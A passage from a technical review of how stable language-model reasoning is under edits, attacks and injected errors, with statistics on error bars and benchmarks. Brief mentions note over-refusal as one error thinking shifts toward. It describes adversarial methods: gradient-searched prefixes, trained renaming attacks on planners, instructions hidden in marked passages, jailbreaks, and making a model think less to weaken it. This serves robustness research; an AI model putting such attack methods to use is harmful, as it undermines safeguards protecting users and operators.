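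*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired standard error, which here gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points for the additional flips. If no problem had flipped both times, the split would be 18 to 6, with a probability of about 0.02 and an interval of about 1 to 11 points. The totals of 6 and 18 are therefore not enough to calculate the uncertainty exactly, so researchers should publish the result for each problem.

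Some overlap is likely because both comparisons use the same first run. If that run produced an unusual answer, both later runs will probably differ from it. The 12 additional flips also aren't enough to determine which problems the edit affected. Finding those problems requires repeated samples of both versions. A problem that the model solves in 8 of 8 original samples and 2 of 8 edited ones is a much stronger candidate than one with a single flip.

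Repeated samples also make the overall estimate more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise due to a model's varying answers to one question from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. A stability test should gain at least as much from pairing, because it compares a model with itself.

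Repeated sampling has diminishing returns, however. In an example of Miller's where the chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from zero to one, two samples per problem cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more problems. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between problems.

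Several answers to one problem are not independent evidence of how a model would do on other problems. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the independent unit. Suppose a test has 200 problems with ten paraphrases each, and the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Its 2,000 results contain no more information than 200, and a standard error calculated as if they were independent is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On a real reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error accounting for this grouping was 3.05 times the one that assumed independence.

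Yang and colleagues' bootstrap method suits scores without a simple formula, such as worst-case accuracy. It redraws the set of problems at random 1,000 times, keeping each problem's control and edited results together, and recalculates the difference each time.

### Many edits and rare failures

A model can have high average accuracy across edits but much lower worst-case accuracy, which is the share of problems it gets right under every edit. If a model is right 95% of the time under each of ten edits, and its failures are independent, its worst-case accuracy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, it could be as high as 95%, if the model fails the same problems under every edit, or as low as 50%, if it fails each problem under at most one edit.

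Real failures tend to occur on the same problems. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on averaged 90.5% in Faghih and colleagues' test, which had about 8.4 paraphrases per question. If failures were independent, worst-case accuracy would be about 43%. The paper reports 71.1% in one table and 88.5% in another, both far above 43%. The lower figure fits the paper's other results better, since the model's answers varied in correctness on 25.1% of the questions it first got right.

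Worst-case accuracy needs a control too. A model that answers every problem correctly in 98% of independent samples would get ten out of ten plain reruns right only 82% of the time. The fair comparison for ten edits is therefore ten reruns of the original problem, scored the same way.

A model that passes every trial in a stability test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For 300 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. It is approximately 3/n when n is large.

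The formula requires independent trials. If the 300 trials are ten paraphrases each of 30 problems, and the paraphrases of a problem always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is nearly 10%. The formula also applies to checks on the edits. *Brittlebench* (2026) has a language model examine 100 edited questions for each combination of benchmark and perturbation type. If such a check found no faulty edits, up to about 3% of the edits could still be faulty.

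### Reporting reasoning length

A model can keep its answer but need much more reasoning to reach it. Von Recum and colleagues measure the percentage change in chain length, excluding the text they inserted, and some of their edits more than doubled the length. Length also needs a control, since Yuan and colleagues found that hardware differences alone changed it by thousands of tokens. If the test sets a token limit, an edit may cause failures just by making the model run out of tokens. Counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones reveals these failures.

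### How a test goes wrong

Selecting problems that a model solved in a single run makes a harmless edit look harmful. Suppose a model solves 500 of 1,000 problems 70% of the time and the other 500 problems 99% of the time. One run would select about 350 of the harder problems and 495 of the easier ones, and the model would get only 87% of them right on a rerun without the edit. Without a control, the missing 13% would look like the effect of the edit. Requiring eight correct runs out of eight would keep only about 29 of the harder problems and raise accuracy on a rerun to 97%. A control that loses nearly as many correct answers as the edited version is a sign of this fault. Von Recum and colleagues reduced the risk by requiring all nine models to solve each problem, but their main results give no recovery rate for unaltered chains. Some of the losses they report for the smallest model may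 therefore be ordinary sampling errors.

Edits that change the correct answer also inflate the flip rate, and a plain rerun doesn't reveal them. One sign of such an edit is that several strong models give the same new answer and are all marked wrong. Faghih and colleagues asked people to check about 1,250 of their paraphrase pairs. On GSM8K, the human judgments agreed with the automatic checks in 92.4% of cases. If most of the disagreements were faulty paraphrases, they could explain much of the drop in average accuracy on that benchmark, about 5 points for most models.

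The team then kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised the agreement to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which the majority answer differed in correctness from the original answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the checks are. That seems right for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones perhaps a third or more of the apparent instability came from faulty paraphrases.

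A faulty automatic grader can record a flip when the answer did not change. If it marks 2% of answers wrongly at random, about 4% of unchanged answers will appear to flip. The control is subject to the same errors, so comparing against it accounts for them. Kaplan similarly argues that an AI judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change.

The biases do not cancel if the edit changes the form of the answer. Replacing "$4" with "4 dollars" may lead a model to write "14 dollars", and a grader looking for "$14" would mark that wrong. Reading the raw answers behind the flips quickly reveals such errors. Reading some of the answers that did not flip is also useful, because a grader can miss real changes.

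Using several graders helps, but discarding the answers they disagree on may remove the least stable ones. Faghih and colleagues accept a grade on factual questions only if at least three of four AI judges agree. This rule may be part of the reason their results for Qwen3-32B with reasoning cover only 275 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions they sampled.

Reporting only total accuracy hides changes that cancel out. On those 275 questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 81.8% both on the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings. But 10 of the 225 questions it first got right (4.4%) were no longer correct by majority vote, and 10 of the other 50 (20.0%) became correct. About 6 more moved between incorrect and not attempted. Without rerunning the original wording, we can't tell how many of these roughly 26 changes the paraphrases caused.

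## Testing changes to the question

A tester can change a question's wording, facts, numbers or names, and a model that handles one kind of change may fail under another. The kinds of change a test includes therefore largely determine which weaknesses it can find. The way the tester chooses edits also matters, because a model that withstands random edits can still fail when the tester searches for the most harmful one.

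### What each kind of edit can reveal

The table shows five kinds of edit to the notebook problem, in which Maya buys 3 notebooks at $4 each and a pen at $2.

| Edit | Example | Weakness that a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What is Maya's total bill?" | Dependence on particular wording |
| Changed names | "Maya" becomes "Lena" | Associations with irrelevant details |
| Changed numbers | 3 notebooks become 5 | A memorised answer, or unreliable arithmetic |
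| Irrelevant sentence | "The shop has 12 shelves." | Trouble deciding which facts matter |
| Altered symbols | A made-up word, with a definition, replaces "costs" | Reliance on familiar meanings over stated rules |

Paraphrasing covers several operations. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) lists separate instructions for shortening a question, changing its grammar and spelling out what its pronouns refer to. For logic problems, another instruction reorders the facts and rules. Reordering leaves each sentence unchanged, so it can reveal that a model depends on reading facts in the order it needs them.

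Changing the numbers in a problem usually changes the correct answer, so the test needs a new answer key. It measures whether the model still applies the right method. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) varied the names and numbers in GSM8K's word problems. CatAttack (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems to make reasoning models answer wrongly. More recent tests change the logic of a problem, require consistent answers across many attempts, or train a second model to find the most damaging edit.

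### Changing the logic but not the answer

Suppose a red, a blue and a yellow book stand on a shelf. The red book is leftmost, and the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. If the last clue changes to "left of the yellow one", the blue and yellow books swap places, but the red book is still leftmost. A model asked for the leftmost book should give the same answer, although the arrangement is different.

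Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) generate such edits automatically in *Beyond Surface Forms*. They start from a version of the problem in formal logic and change one operator, for example "or" to "and", or "less than" to "greater than". A solver confirms that the original answer is still correct, and a language model then rewrites the affected sentence in English. Further edits build on the earlier ones, so the problem moves further from its original form.

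Total accuracy changed very little. On a set of ordering puzzles like the one above, Gemma3-27B solved 84.3% of the original problems and between 84.7% and 85.7% after one to four edits. Qwen3-4B's largest drop with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning was from 88.0% to 84.6%, after two edits to the problems in another set.

These totals make the models look more stable than they were. If a problem allowed only two valid edits, its original answer also counted in the scores for three and four edits, which pulled those scores towards the starting value. Individual answers also changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and these changes mostly cancelled out. Thatikonda and colleagues conclude that models of every size and family often failed to follow the consequences of a changed operator. However, some of the changes may be unrelated to the edits. The null hypothesis in their significance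 test is that the outcome stays the same after an edit, and ordinary sampling variation can also violate that.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

A model can also be accurate on average and still fail often enough to be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but rename things, reorder clauses or change details of an image.

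Each model answered every question six times. The consistent score for a family of four questions is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six for each question are all correct. This measure is strict. A model with one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a consistent score of 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the missed question avoid the mistake.

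The five best models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but their consistent scores averaged 85.8%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones:

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistent score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Only part of the shortfall reflects instability. Averaged over the models, about half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions with mixed results. Refusals also count as failures, and they lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

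When each of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. This was true of 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model. The models evidently had the skill but failed on a particular wording or picture. Many models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failed attempts on it and 11 on the other three questions combined. Random errors would not concentrate like this, so something about the variant must have made it hard.

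Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed it. This selects for difficult cases, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The variants did not have to share a correct answer, so the consistent score measures robustness across related questions rather than decision stability. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, so the benchmark tests vision more than reasoning. In 8% of the wrong answers, models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, much as they did with the altered riddles described earlier.

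### A fixed set of edits or a search for the worst one

Each test so far in this section applies one fixed set of edits to every model. Fixed sets take little compute and make comparisons fair, but they can easily miss rare edits that do great harm. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token prefixes. If one in a million of them made a model answer wrongly, there would be 10¹⁹ harmful prefixes for an attacker to find, but 30 prefixes chosen at random would include one only about 0.003% of the time.

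An adaptive attack searches for harmful perturbations using knowledge of the model or its defence. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) compares random edits with the results of such a search. In its tasks, a model must plan a series of moves, such as picking up a key and unlocking a door, from a list of objects and rules. A conventional planning program works equally well whatever the objects and actions are called. Obadinma and Zhu replaced these names either with random English words or with names from a small language model, which they trained by rewarding it whenever its names made another model's plan fail. A solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution.

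| Model and task | Planning method | Original names | Random words | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, unlock a door | Whole plan at once | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini, unlock a door | Whole plan at once | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unlock a door | Model writes code for a solver | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, go to an object | One move at a time, with feedback | 100% | 99% | 92% |

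The paper highlights a fall in success rate of over 70%, but the falls ranged from 8 to 95 points. Across all 24 combinations of model, task and planning method, the success rate fell by an average of about 17 points with random words and 48 with the trained search. A test with random words alone would have missed most of the weakness. Feedback after every move usually helped, presumably because the model could see the effect of a misunderstood action before choosing the next one.

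Obadinma and Zhu trained the search against a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, because using DeepSeek-R1 would have cost too much, but the search still worked. An attacker therefore doesn't always need access to the target. Both target models date from 2025, so the falls may not be the same size in current models.

When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the new names back into ordinary language, it recovered the meaning of most of them and planned well with the translated version, so difficulty understanding the names does not fully explain the failures. The model seems to have had trouble interpreting the names and planning at the same time. In the task of going to an object, its reasoning contained an average of 61 self-corrections, such as "wait", with the original names, but only about 4 with the vocabularies it failed with most often. In a block-stacking task the two figures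 were 45 and 43, so a drop in self-correction does not explain the failures in general.

### Latent reasoning models under attack

Latent reasoning models might be especially easy to attack, because small changes to vectors can accumulate without appearing as a wrong word. Chen and colleagues tested eight of these models on six benchmarks. Five of the models solve arithmetic word problems, and three answer questions about images. For comparison, they ran similar tests on models that write out their reasoning.

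In the white-box test, the attacker has access to the model's internals. For the text models, the attack puts three or five tokens before the question. In each of up to 30 rounds, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would most favour a chosen wrong answer over the correct one, then tests 40 candidate prefixes. In the fixed-set test, one of 30 true but irrelevant facts comes before the question. Each fact contains a number, such as the number of days in a week, and the same 30 facts are used for every model.

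The table gives results on 300 GSM8K problems. The last column is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the 30 facts.

| Model | Reasoning | Base model | No prefix | Searched five-token prefix | Correct answers kept, fixed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | written | – | 40.7% | 25.3% | 72.6% |
| CODI | latent | Llama 3.2 1B | 56.0% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
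| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | written | – | 77.3% | 61.4% | 85.7% |
| CoLaR | latent | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 27.3% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| RoT | latent | Qwen3-VL-2B | 24.3% | 4.2% | 46.9% |
| PCCoT | latent | GPT-2 (124M) | 48.3% | 1.1% | 44.4% |
| SIM-CoT | latent | GPT-2 (124M) | 42.7% | 0.9% | 40.4% |

Every latent model lost most of its accuracy under the search, while the two models with written reasoning kept most of theirs. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because CODI and the DeepSeek model both scored 98% without a prefix on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems. Five-token prefixes reduced CODI to 7% and the DeepSeek model to 95%.

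Numbers in the prefixes caused much of the damage to CODI. About 70% of the five-token prefixes that the search produced for CODI on GSM8K contained numbers, compared with about 1% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues allowed only non-numerical tokens, CODI's accuracy fell to 26% instead of 7.8%, so removing numbers from the prefix would not make the model safe. The prefixes rarely changed the problem itself. A separate language model classified none of the five-token prefixes, and at most about 2% of the three-token ones for any model and benchmark, as able to change the correct answer.

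The team swapped the latent vectors between runs to test whether the damage passed through them. They gave each model the original question with the vectors from the attacked run, then the attacked question with the vectors from the original run.

| Model | Original question, own vectors | Original question, attacked vectors | Attacked question, own vectors | Attacked question, original vectors |
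|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 27.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 25.3% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 25.7% |
| RoT | 24.3% | 23.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

In CoLaR, nearly all of the damage came through the latent vectors, and restoring them nearly restored the answers. In RoT, swapping the vectors made almost no difference, so the prefix must have affected the answer through something else. CODI fell between the two. Latent reasoning models can therefore fail in quite different ways.

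### How far the comparison reaches

The latent-reasoning and written-reasoning models differ in more than how they reason, so these results alone don't show that written reasoning is safer. Only CODI and CoLaR share a base model with one of the written-reasoning models. PCCoT and SIM-CoT use GPT-2, which is much smaller and older than either written-reasoning model, and RoT uses a base model that neither of them shares.

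Even within those pairs, the latent model has had additional training, which may have made it sensitive to numbers whatever form its reasoning takes. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of latent reasoning, which would require training the same base model on the same problems in both forms and then attacking both.

The search may also make written reasoning look more robust than it is. Gradients pass smoothly through a chain of latent vectors but not through the choice of a word, so a gradient-based search is probably less effective against a model that writes out its reasoning. The DeepSeek model scored about the same on GSM8K against five-token prefixes (61.4%) as against three-token prefixes (60.7%). This hints at a weak search, because one that came close to finding the worst prefix should have done more harm with five tokens than with three.

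The fixed-set test avoids this problem because it uses no gradients. The latent model still did worse in both matched pairs, but CODI's disadvantage was much smaller. CODI kept 64% of its correct answers on GSM8K and Llama kept 73%, whereas under the search CODI kept only 7% of its original accuracy and Llama 62%. This is reasonable evidence that these particular latent models are more fragile than their written-reasoning counterparts, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack, and the evidence doesn't establish that latent reasoning is the cause.

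### Image models whose latent vectors hardly matter

The image results are even harder to interpret as a test of latent reasoning. All three latent image models are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also served as the written-reasoning comparison. The attack makes the small pixel changes described earlier, where LVR's results also appeared. The table compares LVR with the other models on V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in large images. A question counts as correct in the random column only if the model answered it correctly under all 50 random changes.

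| Model | Clean | All 50 random changes | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (written) | 42.0% | 29.0% | 8.7% |
| LVR (latent) | 72.0% | 64.0% | 0.3% |
| Monet (latent) | 70.0% | 61.0% | 3.3% |
| SkiLa (latent) | 73.0% | 64.0% | 6.3% |

The models rank differently under random changes than under searched ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost the largest share of its accuracy under the random changes and the smallest share under the searched ones.

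Attacks were much more effective when they used gradients. On another image benchmark, Chen and colleagues' gradient search reduced LVR's accuracy from 71% to about 3%. A search that used only the model's answer probabilities reduced it to 57% after 50 queries and 49% after 300. Attacks also transferred unpredictably between models. With changes designed to defeat SkiLa, Monet failed every V* question it had previously answered correctly, but still answered 97% of such questions correctly on the other benchmark.

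The attacks caused wrong answers but barely changed the latent vectors. In the cases Chen and colleagues describe, the cosine similarity between vectors from the clean and attacked images was about 0.98 or higher, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But the vectors hardly depended on the question to begin with, so this similarity doesn't show that the latent reasoning withstood the attack. On one benchmark, SkiLa's vectors were about as similar between two unrelated questions (0.980) as between a clean image and its attacked version (0.978).

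Replacing all the latent vectors with zeros confirmed that the models made little use of them. LVR and SkiLa still scored 72% and 73% on V*, and Monet's loss of about 8 points was the largest for any model on any of the three benchmarks. Using vectors from the clean image also did not correct the answer for the attacked image. The attack worked by changing the answer that the model favoured just before its latent reasoning began, and the latent steps did not correct it. These experiments therefore reveal little about how stable latent visual reasoning would be in a model that relied on it, but they show that measuring the stability of a model's internal vectors can be misleading without a check that the vectors affect the answer.

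### When the answer holds but the reasoning does not

A written chain of reasoning can also have little influence on the answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* introduced MATCHA, a method that searches for changes to the input that spoil the written reasoning but leave the answer correct. It first inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five already there. It then uses gradients to replace the inserted tokens that matter most, favouring replacements that change the reasoning but not the answer. A second version makes tiny changes to the vectors that represent the question instead of its text.

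The experiments tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of common-sense questions. On average, between 4% and 15% of the originally correct answers stayed correct while a judging model marked the reasoning as wrong, depending on the model and the version of the attack. Under the token version, a much larger share of the correct answers, between 30% and 50%, became wrong.

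The search added less here than in the planning and latent-reasoning experiments. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B gave right answers with wrong reasoning in 10.0% of cases when tokens were inserted at random, and in 14.7% with MATCHA. Random changes to a question may be enough to disrupt a model's reasoning.

The design limits how far these results apply to reasoning models, because the models had to write their answer before their reasoning. This order let the attack target the reasoning separately, but it also meant that an error in the reasoning could not affect the answer. The experiment shows that models can produce faulty justifications for correct answers, but not that they ignore faulty reasoning when it comes first. Answering first is also unusually hard, and the five models solved only 10% to 25% of the unedited GSM8K problems.

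Some of the edits may also have changed the question. In the paper's opening example, three girls have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the model answers 16 before the edit and 18 after it. The edit inserted a nonsense fragment just before "and Jessica has 2 blue balloons", where it looks like the name of a fourth child. The model counted 2 balloons for this child too, which is a plausible reading of the edited sentence.

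### Does longer thinking make answers more robust?

If an edit misleads a model at first, more reasoning might give it time to notice the mistake, or more opportunities to go wrong. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported strong evidence for the first possibility in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They gave o1-preview and o1-mini mathematics problems and a marked passage that the models were told to ignore. An attacker filled the passage with text meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. They varied both the strength of the attack and the amount of reasoning.

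For an attack of any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. This was true when the attacker supplied many examples of the wrong behaviour, and when another language model revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. More reasoning usually helped even against vectors that the researchers had optimised using gradients and inserted in place of words, although enough unrestricted vectors nearly always succeeded. In some cases, the success rate rose before it fell. The researchers think that a model needs a certain amount of reasoning before it can follow the attacker's instructions.

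The benefit was small or absent when the rule was ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmful and harmless uses. When 40 human testers tried to make o1-preview break content rules, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at all three levels in between. An attacker could also make o1-mini more vulnerable by getting it to think less.

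In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped the reasoning at a set limit, or added "Wait" to keep it going. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of misleading instructions that QwQ-32B ignored in its final response rose from about 35% to 75%. But in the reasoning of one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with no trace of the attacker's instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose.

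These findings are compatible because they concern different failures. Lengthening a text can only add chances for unwanted words to appear, even if the model later rejects them. Such words in the reasoning matter if they reveal a secret or trigger an action before the final response, but they don't make the final decision less stable.

The results for harmful requests are mixed. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning made models substantially more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to break its rules. More reasoning made little difference when another language model could keep rewording each request, and Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit in their own test. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that thinking in four open models mostly shifted the balance between complying too readily and refusing too often,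 and that no model consistently improved on both. A test that measured only one of these errors could have shown a gain or a loss in robustness, depending on which error it measured.

More thinking also seems to help little when a model has misread its input. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that attacks in OpenAI's own image test succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% at the highest level of reasoning. They argue that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it can still represent the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. They found that longer reasoning did little for one open image model until they retrained the part that processes images to withstand attacks. The same extra reasoning then brought a significant improvement.

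Other studies find that longer reasoning is associated with worse answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. When misleading passages were added to the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark for every model tested.

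This does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes another explanation, that long answers often begin with a flawed approach that the model struggles to recover from. Suppose half of a model's runs start well, finish quickly and are right 95% of the time. The other half start badly, and would be right 20% of the time if stopped early and 60% if allowed to continue. Letting them continue raises overall accuracy from 57.5% to 77.5%, yet the long runs are still less accurate than the short ones. Zaremba and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Asking for more reasoning made attacks less successful on average, but at every level of requested reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.

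Extra reasoning can nevertheless do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that models often continue reasoning after reaching a correct solution and sometimes replace it with a wrong one. The overall effect depends on whether models lose more correct answers this way than they gain by fixing wrong ones, so the most useful experiments control the amount of reasoning and compare total scores.

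In 2026, such experiments mostly found that more thinking helped. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B handled distracting documents better with its thinking mode on, but used about six times as many tokens. Kelly and colleagues varied the thinking effort of 21 models on their easy questions. The chance of getting at least one answer right in a family was near 100% at any effort, but the consistent score of Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at high effort. These questions contain no attacks, so the result concerns ordinary variation between questions and runs.

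As in the attack studies, the gains from extra thinking were much larger for text than for images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its consistent score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The effect of lowering effort also varied widely between models. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra's consistent score fell by only 2.5 points and Gemini 4 Neon's did not fall at all, while the score of GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model at full effort, fell by between 18 and 20 points.

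## Testing errors placed in the middle of the reasoning

A model can also go wrong when the question is intact but a step of the reasoning is faulty. The fault may be the model's own mistake or come from a search result, a program's output or another model's text that it reads while reasoning. To study this, researchers take a chain of thought that led to the right answer, damage it partway through, and let the model continue. Models nearly always recovered in one study but often failed in two others. QwQ-32B scored over 99% in the first study and about 80% in one of the others.

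### How the test works

Suppose a model solves the notebook problem by writing that the notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars and then adding 2 for the pen. The tester cuts the chain after the first step, changes 12 to 15, and has the same model continue. The model can now do one of three things:

- follow the error, and write 15 + 2 = 17
- correct the error, by remarking that 3 × 4 is 12 and then writing 12 + 2 = 14
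- ignore the error, and write 12 + 2 = 14 without comment

The second and third continuations get the same score, which matters a great deal for interpreting the results.

The tester has to put the altered text inside the model's reasoning and leave the reasoning unfinished, so that the model continues it as its own. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. The main design choices are whose reasoning to corrupt, where to cut it off, and what to insert.

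### Near-complete recovery from wrong steps

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's own reasoning chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. At each cut they made seven different changes separately, then sampled eight continuations of each altered chain, about 2.9 million in total.

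Two of the changes should be harmless, two add noise, and three are meant to mislead. The table gives scores for four of the models on the mathematics problems at the earliest cut. The scores appear to be the share of all continuations that reached the right answer. The first two models are small versions of DeepSeek-R1, made by training other models on its reasoning.

| Change to the chain | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
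|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 85.1% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase of the whole chain so far | 79.1% | 81.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Random characters in the last step | 80.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| Wrong step | 81.6% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Invented mathematical fact | 82.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
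| Opening of an unrelated chain | 82.5% | 91.8% | 48.7% | 96.6% |

The first row is the closest to a control, because the inserted step is correct. With a wrong step at this cut, none of the nine models scored more than 3.5 points below its result in that row. Most of the smallest model's losses therefore have little to do with the error itself.

Some of the "wrong" steps may be correct, however. In the paper's main example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The supposedly wrong step, written by another language model, correctly describes the new number as 500 plus the original and as 12 less than nine times the original. The paper describes a check on its paraphrases but none on its wrong steps. The models recovered about equally well from invented facts, and the paper's example of one is plainly false, which gives some reassurance that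 they can recover from real errors.

Errors usually did less harm when they came later in the reasoning. The smallest model scored 81.6% when the wrong step came at the first cut and 93.3% when it came at the last, presumably because a late cut leaves most of the correct reasoning in place.

Repeated errors hurt the weaker models most. On the logic problems, the team inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

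The ability of the model that continues a chain seems to matter more than the quality of the chain. When QwQ-32B continued damaged chains from the smallest model, it solved 97.1% of the problems by the majority criterion. The smallest model solved 67.1% when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65.3% it solved with its own chains.

### Expressed doubt, and the harm done by a paraphrase

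After a disruption, models often write "Wait" or say that something looks wrong. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after each change expressed doubt. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning did. The share jumped after noise and misleading text, rose least after a correct step from another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains of reasoning that ended correctly.

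Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed hesitations and self-checks, so only 6.8% of sentences before the cut expressed doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Accuracy also fell for many models. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 98.8% after a correct step from another model but 83.2% after an early paraphrase.

Faulty paraphrases can explain at most part of this drop. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of a sample of the mathematical paraphrases to be equivalent to the originals, so even if every faulty one led to a wrong answer, they would account for only about 7 of the 16 lost points. Paraphrasing also replaced the whole chain up to the cut, while the other changes affected only one step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of style from the effect of changing more text.

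The paper concludes that doubt is an important recovery mechanism and that suppressing it does harm. QwQ-32B is a counterexample to the second claim, because it answered about 99% of the mathematics problems correctly even though paraphrasing shortened its remaining reasoning by 44% on average. Losing the hesitant style may hurt only models that depend on it.

To test the effect of doubt more directly, the team appended "Wait" after each change in the logic problems and measured how many more problems the models solved by the majority criterion. At the earliest cut, this added 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated reasoning chain, 3.2 after a Wikipedia paragraph and 0.9 after a wrong step. Averaged over all seven changes, EXAONE-Deep-32B gained 10.9 points and QwQ-32B gained 0.3. Prompting a model to reconsider therefore helps when it would otherwise have continued without doing so,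 but most of these models already recovered from wrong steps and had little left to gain.

### Recovery can be expensive

Models that kept their answer often needed much more text to do so, especially when the inserted passage was unrelated to the problem. QwQ-32B's reasoning grew by 16% on average after a wrong step and by 167% after a Wikipedia paragraph. The smallest model's reasoning grew by 32% and 665%, respectively.

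Phi-4-reasoning-plus is unusual because its chains grew by 331% to 625% after every change, including the harmless ones. Growth that large after a correct step can't come from repairing an error. It may come from cutting and restarting the chain, but checking this would require restarting a chain without altering it.

### Recognising a bad thought without recovering from it

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results for some of the same models. The study used four kinds of unhelpful thought: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a complete but wrong solution. For example, one question asked for p(8), the value of a polynomial at 8, and the altered version asked for p(6).

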